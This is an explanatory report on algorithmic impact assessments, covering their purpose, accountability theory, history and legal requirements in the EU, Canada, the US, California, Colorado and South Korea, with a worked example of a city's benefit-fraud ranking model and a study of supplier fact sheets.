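# Impact assessments for AI systems: how they are done, who takes part, and what is made public

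## What an AI impact assessment is and what it is for

An AI impact assessment, also called an algorithmic impact assessment, is a documented inquiry into how a particular AI system, in a particular use, is likely to affect people and society. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries out the assessment before the system goes into use, and revises it when the system or its surroundings change. ISO and IEC published the international standard for these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. ISO (2025) describes the task as working out how a system's foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society as a whole. IEC (2025) says the standard is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

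Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparative study from a New York research institute, defines impact assessment as a process that documents an undertaking, evaluates the impacts it might cause and assigns responsibility for them. A document that lists dangers without saying who must deal with them does not meet this definition.

The same study distinguishes impacts from harms. A harm is what happens to a person, such as a qualified applicant unfairly losing a job. An impact is something an assessor can measure in its place, such as a gap between a hiring program's error rates for men and for women. Assessors need these substitutes because they are comparing a world with the system to a world without it, and nobody can observe both. But a substitute can differ greatly from the harm it represents. Error rates, for example, don't measure the harm a system does when it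 works as intended. Face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong man, but even if it made no errors, it could still frighten people away from a demonstration.

An invented case, the benefits example, makes this concrete. A city receives 10,000 benefit claims a year. It has always drawn 1,000 of them at random and sent those to an investigator, and a claim under investigation goes unpaid until the investigator closes the file. Now the city buys a model that ranks all 10,000 claims by how likely they are to contain an error or a fraud, and it plans to send the top 1,000 to the investigator instead. Its assessment would usually have these parts:

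1. A description of the system and its use: what data the model ranks on, who sees the ranking, what the investigator does next, and which alternatives the city considered, including keeping the random draw.
2. The affected people. All 10,000 claimants are on the list, the 1,000 under investigation above all, and so are their children, who never filed a claim.
3. The possible harms, with a judgement of how likely and how severe each one is. A family that waits two months for its money may fall behind on the rent.
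4. Mitigation, meaning measures that make a harm less likely, less severe or easier to put right. The city could go on paying while the investigator works.
5. A decision by a named person to go ahead, change the plan or stop, in view of the risk that remains.
6. A report that someone outside the project can read.
7. A review, with a date and with events that bring it forward.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds what the system depends on and how to get out of the contract, two things that buyers easily forget to write down. It also says that the assessment should be reopened after a material change in the model, the provider or the context. Real assessments are often less thorough. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, looked at policies from more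 than 20 governments and found that most assessments then in use were internal self-assessments, were often unpublished, and did not substantially involve affected communities.

### Four inquiries that resemble it

A technical model evaluation measures how well a model does its task. Suppose the supplier tests the ranking on old files and finds errors in 300 of the top 1,000 claims, against 100 in a random draw. The purchase looks good, since the model finds more errors and the number of blameless people under investigation falls from 900 to 700. But suppose one migrant community files a fifth of the claims, makes no more errors than anyone else, and accounts for 500 of those 700 people. The number of its members who wait for their money without cause would rise from about 180 a year under the random draw to 500 under the model. The test produced the raw numbers, but measuring accuracy gives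 nobody a reason to break them down by community or to find out what two months without benefit do to a household, so the impact assessment has to do both.

A product conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Under the EU's AI Act, this is the responsibility of the provider, the organisation that develops the system or places it on the market, and the Act relies on technical standards for it. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, doubts that a standard procedure can capture effects on rights, since these vary with the technology, the context of use and the kinds of people affected. The benefits example supports his doubt, because the supplier may sell the same ranking to fifty cities without knowing that this one stops payment during an investigation. The conformity assessment and the impact assessment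 still depend on each other. The provider's file should already cover fundamental rights in general terms, and the city cannot assess a model without information from the provider. Mantelero finds the Act vague about this flow of information.

An audit checks a system or an organisation against set criteria, and the auditor usually comes from outside. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership distinguish a technical audit, which tests one hypothesis by looking at inputs and outputs, from a regulatory audit, which resembles a financial inspection. In the city, a technical auditor might submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's place of birth and compare their ranks. A regulatory auditor might check whether investigators close files within the legal time limit. Both need an existing system, whereas an assessment can begin when the city has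 only a plan. Outside audits can help reduce bias. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Gender Shades project found commercial face recognition least accurate on darker-skinned women, and how a follow-up a year later found less bias in the products the project had tested than in other products. But an auditor with no formal tie to the company cannot see inside the system or require anyone to change it.

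Impact evaluation has the most confusing name, because it measures effects after the fact. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of outcomes that aims to establish whether, how far, how and why an intervention had its intended impacts. Establishing this requires a comparison group. The city could choose half its districts at random, let the model select claims there, keep the random draw in the rest, and compare rent arrears a year later. Or it could compare people just either side of the cut-off. Claim number 1,000 goes to the investigator and claim number 1,001 does not, though the two are nearly alike, so the investigation probably caused any later difference between the two groups.

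An assessment, by contrast, is a forecast. Watkins, Moss and colleagues note in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessment done before a system is used can draw only on existing information, such as earlier uses and behaviour in test environments. The British guidance reports that few impact evaluations of AI in government exist, so most of these forecasts go unchecked. It also advises departments to record precisely how things work before the AI is introduced. Without a record of how its random draw performed, the city will have nothing to compare the model with.

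### Accountability as a relation

None of these inquiries, including the assessment, makes the city accountable to anybody. Most writers on the subject take their idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only make recommendations and leave parliament to apply pressure. If no consequences are possible, in Bovens's view, the actor is only providing information.

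In the benefits example, the actor is the city's benefits department, and the forum might be the city council, the data protection authority or a court hearing a claimant's appeal. The assessment can supply the explanation, and a good one also supplies the justification, because it records which alternatives the department rejected and why. It also eases what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, outsiders' difficulty in working out who contributed what to a policy. The supplier built the ranking, a manager set the cut at 1,000 and an investigator stopped the payment, so each can blame the others, but a signed decision identifies someone the council can question.

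The rest of what accountability requires has to come from outside the document. A law or a council resolution must oblige the department to answer, and somebody other than the department must have the power to question it, judge it and make it change its plans. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because publishing files does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. He does not count consultation as accountability either, because consultation feeds into a policy in advance, whereas accountability in his sense looks back. This is awkward for an impact assessment, which the department writes before the system has done anything. Accountability comes later, when the council compares the forecast with a year of errors and complaints and asks the department about the difference. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reads Bovens in much the same way,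 holding that any record can support accountability provided it helps someone give an account to a forum.

Accountability becomes a problem when the actor is also its own forum. Metcalf and colleagues find this in human rights assessments, where a company commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on. They cite the assessment that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility in 2018, on the company's role in the conflict in Myanmar. The report identified impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. It did not mention the refugee crisis, in which some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and to which critics accused Facebook of contributing. Facebook did publish the report and removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military. Defenders of such assessments reply that the public is the forum, since it can boycott and condemn, and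 Bovens does allow informal consequences. But he also requires that the actor be obliged to explain itself. A company that can choose whether to commission a study and whether to release it has no such obligation, so by his definition the critics of these assessments have the stronger case.

Making developers answer to a regulator may not be enough either. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that the public should be a third party, able to challenge both the regulator and the developer, usually in court. Otherwise, they argue, the regulator's standards drift towards those of the industry. They add that developers do most of the documenting and so choose what to include. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangers, because the law can hold them liable for those they knew about.

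### Where the practice comes from

AI impact assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment. The statement combines findings from biologists, chemists, archaeologists and others on a single project, and citizens can challenge an inadequate one in court. Whether these statements have led to better decisions is harder to establish. Privacy impact assessments spread from the mid-1990s. Congress required them of federal agencies in 2002, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made a related exercise, the data protection impact assessment, compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data. Human rights impact assessments developed around mines and other industrial projects. Mantelero observes that businesses have mostly used them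 after problems arose, and have remained free to choose among the remedies.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a process for public agencies to follow before they commit to a system. The agency first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system", wide enough to include software that assigns children to schools but narrow enough to exclude a spell-checker. It then discloses each existing or planned system, including its purpose and reach, assesses each for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public then comments. If the agency has hidden a system or done the assessment badly, people can go to an oversight body or a court, and they should be able to stop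 the system from going into use. The process repeats on a schedule, such as every two years.

Two parts of the plan responded to past problems. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy over testing and validation, because an agency cannot explain a system it is not allowed to examine. The duty to assess a system would apply however the agency acquired it. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. AI Now was also trying to build what Bovens calls the forum into the procedure. Reisman and colleagues contrasted their scheme with the European data protection assessment, which has no built-in review by outside researchers and which organisations do not have to share with the public.

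Canada made assessment mandatory for federal agencies a year later. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, agencies must complete a questionnaire whose points add up to a risk level, as Kaye (2024) describes in *AI Governance on the Ground*. The higher the level, the stricter the requirements for using the system. Metcalf and colleagues report that Canadian critics consider a scored list of yes-or-no questions a shallow form of accountability, since an agency can complete it without explaining how the system works.

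The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did much to strengthen the demand in Europe for assessment before use. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A small paperwork mistake could cost a family its benefit for the whole year, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped to choose which applications officials would check. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. Later that year the interior ministry released the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a guided discussion tool for public bodies.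 In 2022 the lower house of parliament called for a compulsory assessment before any public body uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A test of the model might have exposed the nationality indicator, but the repayment rule that ruined families was not part of the model. Only an assessment of the whole process, from ranking applications to demanding repayment, would have covered that rule.

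## Working out whether an assessment is required, and of whom

As of December 2026, few organisations have a binding legal duty to carry out an assessment designed for AI. Federal departments in Canada and federal agencies in the United States do. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) becomes compulsory only on 2 December 2027. Colorado repealed its duty in May 2026, before it had applied, and under South Korea's law companies need only make an effort to carry out an assessment. Privacy law covers many more organisations, so one that searches only for AI laws can easily miss a duty that binds it. The EU has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018, and California has required a similar risk assessment from businesses since January 2026.

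### Who owes a FRIA

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A private clinic or a housing association may therefore have to carry one out, while a supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants does not.

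The system must also fall within one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists eight areas in which AI counts as high-risk, including employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential benefits. Article 27 exempts one of the eight, critical infrastructure, so a municipal water company need not assess the AI that keeps its pumps within safe limits, although a failure could leave a district without water. It also exempts AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. This exemption usually applies when a public hospital buys software to read X-rays, because EU law treats the software as a medical device.

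Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's judgement. The provider decides this itself and must document the decision before the system goes on the market. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for the exemption. A deployer whose provider says a system is not high-risk should ask for the document and first check whether the system profiles people.

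The duty applies to the first use of a system. The city in the benefits example would assess its ranking model once, before it processes the first claims, and not again for each year's 10,000 claims. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment, but must update any of the FRIA's six required elements that change or go out of date. Article 27 doesn't define "similar", so a second department that wants the same model for housing aid, where a stopped payment can lead to eviction, would be wise to read the first department's assessment before reusing it.

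### What the 2026 amendment changed

The FRIA was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, came nine days before that date and postponed the requirement for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It also rewrote the paragraph on overlap with data protection law. Under the old wording, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA. Now, where a DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. The regulation did not change which deployers must carry out a FRIA.

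The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late, several national authorities did not yet exist, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. Starting on time would have raised costs without the support that was supposed to accompany the rules. The argument for cross-references is that a city that has already described its data, claimants and safeguards in a DPIA gains nothing by describing them again.

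Civil society groups had objected from the start. In November 2025 more than a hundred organisations and trade unions, including the digital rights network EDRi, urged the Commission to halt the wider omnibus package, which they saw as a rollback of digital rights presented as simplification. Some already thought the original article too weak. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls for affected people to take an active part and criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, neither of which the amendment addressed. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, welcomed simplification in a press release (FRA, 2025), but "not at the expense of fundamental rights, particularly in high-risk areas".

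Of the two changes, the cross-references look harmless as long as deployers respect the condition attached to them. A DPIA section on data security doesn't cover whether a family can pay its rent, and an authority that receives a FRIA made mostly of such sections should send it back. The delay is more serious. If the city in the benefits example switched on its model on the original date, it would send about 1,330 claims to the investigator before any FRIA fell due. Late technical standards are also a weaker reason for delaying deployers' duties than providers' duties, since a city doesn't need a standard to ask what happens to people whose payments stop. It does need information from its supplier, though, and the supplier's duties moved to the same later date.

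The treatment of older systems could matter more than the sixteen months. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. According to the amendment's recitals, whether a system qualifies depends on when the first unit of its type and model was sold or put into service in the EU. Later units of the same model are also covered, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the recital is taken literally, a city that buys an unchanged 2026 model in 2028 might not have to do a FRIA at first, because another city bought the model earlier. The recital is mainly about manufacturers and certification, so a deployer shouldn't rely on it without asking the authority. In any case, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems intended for public authorities only until August 2030 to comply.

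Deployers will have to use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. The template is not yet final. On 16 November 2026 the Commission announced a draft questionnaire with an explanatory notice, open for comment until 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to test it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will send the completed final version to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Organisations that want to start earlier can draw on DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that covers both data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments and begins with separate checks of whether each is needed.

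### When a DPIA is already due

Organisations in the EU may have to carry out an assessment before the 2027 date. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires anyone who decides why and how to use personal data to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This applies to companies and public bodies of any size.

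The article names three uses that always require a DPIA: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects; large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records; and large-scale monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases. For other uses, the European regulators' joint guidelines list nine warning signs, including scoring, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and the power to keep someone from a service or a contract. A use that shows two of the nine usually needs a DPIA. The benefits example shows at least four: the model scores people, it operates on a large scale, many of the people depend on the money, and a high score can delay their payments.

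The report normally stays inside the organisation. If the risk remains high after mitigation, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

### Canada: support counts as much as decision

Canada's rule defines a relevant system most broadly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers whatever a department uses, from a large system to a simple statistical model, to reach an administrative decision about a client or to make "a related assessment". It defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, and the techniques it lists include plain rules-based systems. Having an official make the final decision doesn't exempt a system. If the benefits department were federal, the ranking would be a related assessment about a claimant even if the investigator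 decided every case personally. The directive would also cover a spreadsheet that awarded points for missing receipts.

The department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the government's scored questionnaire, and release the results before the system goes into production. It must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive does not cover systems in a test environment or several watchdogs that report to Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. It also does not cover provinces, cities or private companies, unless they choose to adopt the questionnaire.

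### United States: federal agencies, Colorado and California

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must say so in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

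Under the memorandum, small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Software that only follows human-written rules is not AI under the memorandum, so the spreadsheet of missing receipts, which is covered in Canada, would be exempt. Intelligence agencies are also exempt.

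Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make existing high-impact systems comply or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on inquiries to 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had posted no update. Relabelling may have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone, but the agencies that decide whether the requirements apply are also the ones that would have to do the work.

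The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category. Yet pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible only if a person actually does the evaluating, and a recruiter with 3,000 applications and a ranked list may look at only the top fifty.

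Colorado's 2024 law would have made it the first state with a general duty to assess, requiring impact assessments from companies that use high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. After delays, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The old law never takes effect, and the new one drops impact assessments, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out what replaces them: notice to consumers, a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, a right to ask for human review, and technical documentation from developers to deployers. These duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company might delay them. The Electronic Privacy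 Information Center (EPIC) objects that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt. Companies that are covered will have to explain individual adverse decisions afterwards, but they won't have to assess a system's overall effects before using it.

California instead requires assessments through privacy law. Since 1 January 2026, businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act have had to assess certain uses of personal information before starting them. The Act applies to for-profit companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million, and not to government bodies. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* (2025) describes several triggers, including selling personal information, processing sensitive data, and using automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job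 or a loan. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* explains that the last trigger covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside that trigger if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other information and can overrule it, though another trigger may still apply.

Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already running when the rules began. By 1 April 2028 they must send the agency information about the assessments they made in 2026 and 2027, according to JD Supra's *California Risk Assessments*. They have to hand over the full reports only on demand (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026) says that staff whose duties include handling the information in question must take part in the assessment.

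### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under Article 35, companies that offer products or services using high-impact AI should "endeavour" to assess effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. The high-impact areas include medical devices, hiring, loan screening, energy and decisions on public services. The assessment is not a firm duty. The incentive to do one comes from procurement, since state bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. Companies do have a firm duty to check beforehand whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer.

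| Law | Who must assess | What triggers the duty | When | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (FRIA) | Public bodies; private providers of public services; users of credit scoring and of life and health insurance pricing systems | First use of an Annex III high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Market surveillance authority |
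| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 35 (DPIA) | Anyone who decides why and how to use personal data | Likely high risk to people | Before the use begins, since May 2018 | Stays inside; data protection authority if high risk remains |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making (AIA) | Most federal departments | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client | Before production, in force since April 2019 | Government website |
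| US, memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, except intelligence | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Before deployment; existing systems by 3 April 2026 | The official who accepts the risk; OMB on request |
| California, privacy regulations | For-profit businesses above set thresholds | Listed uses of personal information, including automated significant decisions | Before the activity, since 1 January 2026; older activities by 31 December 2027 | Information to the privacy agency from April 2028; full report on demand |
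| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Nobody | None; duties of notice, explanation and review instead | From 1 January 2027 | Not applicable |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Companies offering high-impact AI (effort only) | AI in a listed area such as hiring, lending or public services | Before the offer, since 22 January 2026 | No general duty to file |

### Four cases

Suppose the city in the benefits example is in the EU and wants to start using the model in March 2027. It must do a DPIA but doesn't need a FRIA yet. If it starts in 2028 instead, it should plan for a FRIA too, subject to the grace period for older models, because it is a public body and Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The supplier may make the weak argument that the model doesn't decide anything and only picks files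 for a human to read. The model estimates whether a claim is sound, and payment stops once a claim is picked. Ranking claimants by likely fraud is also profiling, which rules out the exemption for preparatory tasks. An American city with the same model would have no obligations under any of the rules in the table, whereas a federal benefits agency would have to presume that the model is high-impact.

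Among private companies, Article 27 applies mainly to banks that score applicants for personal loans. From December 2027, such a bank will have to carry out a FRIA for a model first used after that date, but not for a model that only detects fraud or only scores companies. The bank must already carry out a DPIA, and the credit agency that supplies the scores may have to do one too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In California, much of the bank's loan data is outside the privacy act, because a federal financial privacy law already governs it. In South Korea, loan screening is high-impact, so the bank should at least try to carry out an assessment.

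A private employer in the EU that buys a filter to read CVs and discard the weakest half does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though Annex III lists such software as high-risk, because the employer is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. A public hospital that uses the same filter to hire nurses must carry one out. From the applicants' point of view this difference is hard to justify, and it illustrates the limited scope that CECU complains about. The private employer will nearly always have to carry out a DPIA, however, because the filter scores people and can prevent them from getting a job. California requires a risk assessment for a filter that discards applications before any person sees them. In Colorado, applicants will get a notice and, if they are rejected, an explanation. New York City has its own hiring law, which requires a bias audit instead.

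The last case is a chatbot on the city's website that answers questions about opening hours and forms. It makes no decisions about people and is not on the Annex III list, so no FRIA is required, although the AI Act does require the chatbot's provider to design it so that people know they are talking to a machine. Canada's rules and M-25-21 would not normally require an assessment either. Whether a DPIA is required depends on what the chatbot keeps. People may mention illness or debt, and a year of such stored conversations is sensitive data on a large scale. Wrong answers can also do harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. If the city later lets the chatbot estimate entitlements or take in claims, it should check the table again, because the chatbot will then be doing part of a caseworker's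 job.

### Screening when no law applies

An organisation with no duty to carry out assessments still has to decide which of its systems deserve a full one, because it can't fully assess them all. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, published a two-stage tool for public authorities in 2021. Staff first complete a short checklist for every automated system. The answers show which issues need documenting, and staff then use a second, longer checklist to write a transparency report on those issues. Checking a harmless system takes little time but still leaves a record that it was checked.

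A company or a small charity can make a shorter screen from the triggers in the laws above:

1. Does the output affect a particular person's money, work, home, health, schooling or freedom?
2. Does anything happen to that person before a human being has looked at the case?
3. Does the system score, rank or sort people, or use sensitive information about them?
4. Are many of the people children, or dependent on the organisation?
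5. Would a mistake be hard to notice or hard to put right?

It is sensible to require a full assessment when the answer is yes to the first question and at least one other. The benefits ranking gets five yeses. The simple chatbot probably gets none, or one if it stores what people type. None of the questions is about whether the software is AI, because a family whose payment has stopped is no better off if its claim was picked using a spreadsheet.

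Whoever fills in the screen should write a one-sentence reason for each no, and someone outside the project should read those reasons. A project team that wants to launch by spring has an incentive to answer no, and question 2 is the easiest to get wrong. In the city's plan, the payment stops when a file is opened, which may be weeks before anyone reads it. A team could still honestly write that a human always looks first, because an investigator reads every file the model selects.

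## Getting the facts about the system from its supplier and its users

Before rating any risk, the assessor has to know what the system does, how many people it affects and how often it goes wrong. The supplier can provide only some of this information, so the deployer has to get the rest from its own records and from the staff who will use the output.

| What the assessor must know | Where to find it | What to do if it is missing |
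|---|---|---|
| Purpose, including uses that are off limits | Business case, tender, supplier's instructions | Have the manager who will own the system write and sign a sentence on it |
| The alternative without AI | Records of the present process and the staff who run it | Measure the present process for a few months before the switch |
| Data: what the model learned from, what it reads in use, who collected both | Supplier for the training data, the deployer's database managers for the rest | Assume the training data do not resemble the local population, and test locally |
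| Error rates, by group | Supplier's test report, or a test on closed cases | Run the system silently beside the old process and compare |
| Who acts on the output, and how | The staff concerned, at their desks | Watch a trial run |
| Volume | Last year's case records | Take the highest plausible figure and label it an estimate |
| Routes of complaint | Decision letters, appeals office, helpline | Set up a route before launch |

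The assessment should list any fact that is still missing, with a date and the name of whoever could supply it. Otherwise someone will later take the blank to mean there is no problem.

Staff often know things that aren't in any document. In the benefits example, an investigator might mention that opened files wait three weeks in a queue and that nobody has time to ask why the model picked a claim. Helpline staff know which letters people don't understand.

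Error rates by group are usually the hardest fact to get from a supplier, but a deployer can sometimes work them out itself. The city's 1,000 closed files from last year are a fair sample of all claims because they were drawn at random, and the city knows which of them contained errors. It can ask the supplier to run the model on those files, then check the 100 it ranks highest. Suppose 70 of those 100 claims had no errors, and 50 of the 70 came from the migrant community that files a fifth of all claims. The full sample holds about 180 sound claims from that community and 720 from everyone else, so the model wrongly picked about 28% of the community's sound claims and 3% of everyone else's.

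This test requires a record of who belongs to the community, but no access to the model's code. Where the law restricts such records, neighbourhood may serve as a rough substitute. A city whose officials had always picked claims on suspicion could not run the test, because it could learn nothing from its files about the people nobody suspected.

### Why the supplier holds the rest

Governments buy most of their AI from private suppliers, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues. Governments therefore had no part in choosing the training data or designing the tests for those systems. The paper cites an earlier study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, based on open records requests to 42 American agencies. The study found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as the training data or the inputs behind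 a decision.

Suppliers often treat their data, the variables a model uses and their tuning methods as trade secrets. Confidentiality clauses in a contract can also stop a city from sharing what it learns with the council or with other cities considering the product. Some buyers have little bargaining power. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told a reporter that the university was "almost 90 per cent dependent on a single major US technology provider", a remark van den Beukel repeats in *Can universities still free themselves from the grip of Big Tech?* A spokesperson for the Dutch education sector's IT cooperative declined to give a figure but agreed that most office software comes from the United States.

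European law gives deployers a little help in getting information from suppliers. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that processes personal data on a deployer's behalf must agree in the contract to assist with the DPIA and allow audits. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require providers of Annex III high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Until then, a city that wants those figures has to negotiate for them.

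### What suppliers wrote on 39 fact sheets

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American state and local governments that began in 2023, tried to solve the problem with a standard form, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open questions for suppliers about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public organisations use the form, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed sheets. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

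Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two researchers also read 39 completed sheets and scored them from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (a substantive answer), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The team attended the coalition's meetings as volunteers throughout. At one of the coalition's summits, they held a one-hour workshop where suppliers and officials discussed the early findings, and they used those discussions in developing the recommendations.

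Suppliers did best at explaining what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning the top score on intended use and its limits. They did worse on training data, where 22 sheets earned the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Ten more sheets listed a type of data, such as old project files from municipal permit offices, but rarely identified the municipalities. The remaining seven contained a substantive answer.

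The information on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets (22 by another count in the same paper) contained no results, and 18 of the 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. Others gave a number that no buyer could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". In the benefits example, where one claim in ten contains an error, a model that never flagged a claim would be 90% accurate. No supplier reported a test on a public dataset, which makes products hard to compare.

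Some suppliers answered with advertising. One responded to a question about performance by citing a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a budget holder but doesn't measure mistakes in the reports. Others promised to "revolutionize government operations" or to give "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Many suppliers left the field for their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

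The interviews largely explain this. The public registry works as a marketplace, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Suppliers also feared that competitors would read the sheets or obtain them through freedom of information requests. Many suppliers could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about how it was trained. Not every official wanted the detail, either. A city finance specialist cared whether a product solved the problem and had no interest in the programming.

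Suppliers and officials still valued the form as the start of a working relationship, and buyers can follow up on vague answers. If a supplier writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who reviews what, and how often the reviewer changes the result. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheets this way. They advise governments not to rely on the sheets for rigorous technical evaluation, and advise the coalition not to certify quality on the sheets alone.

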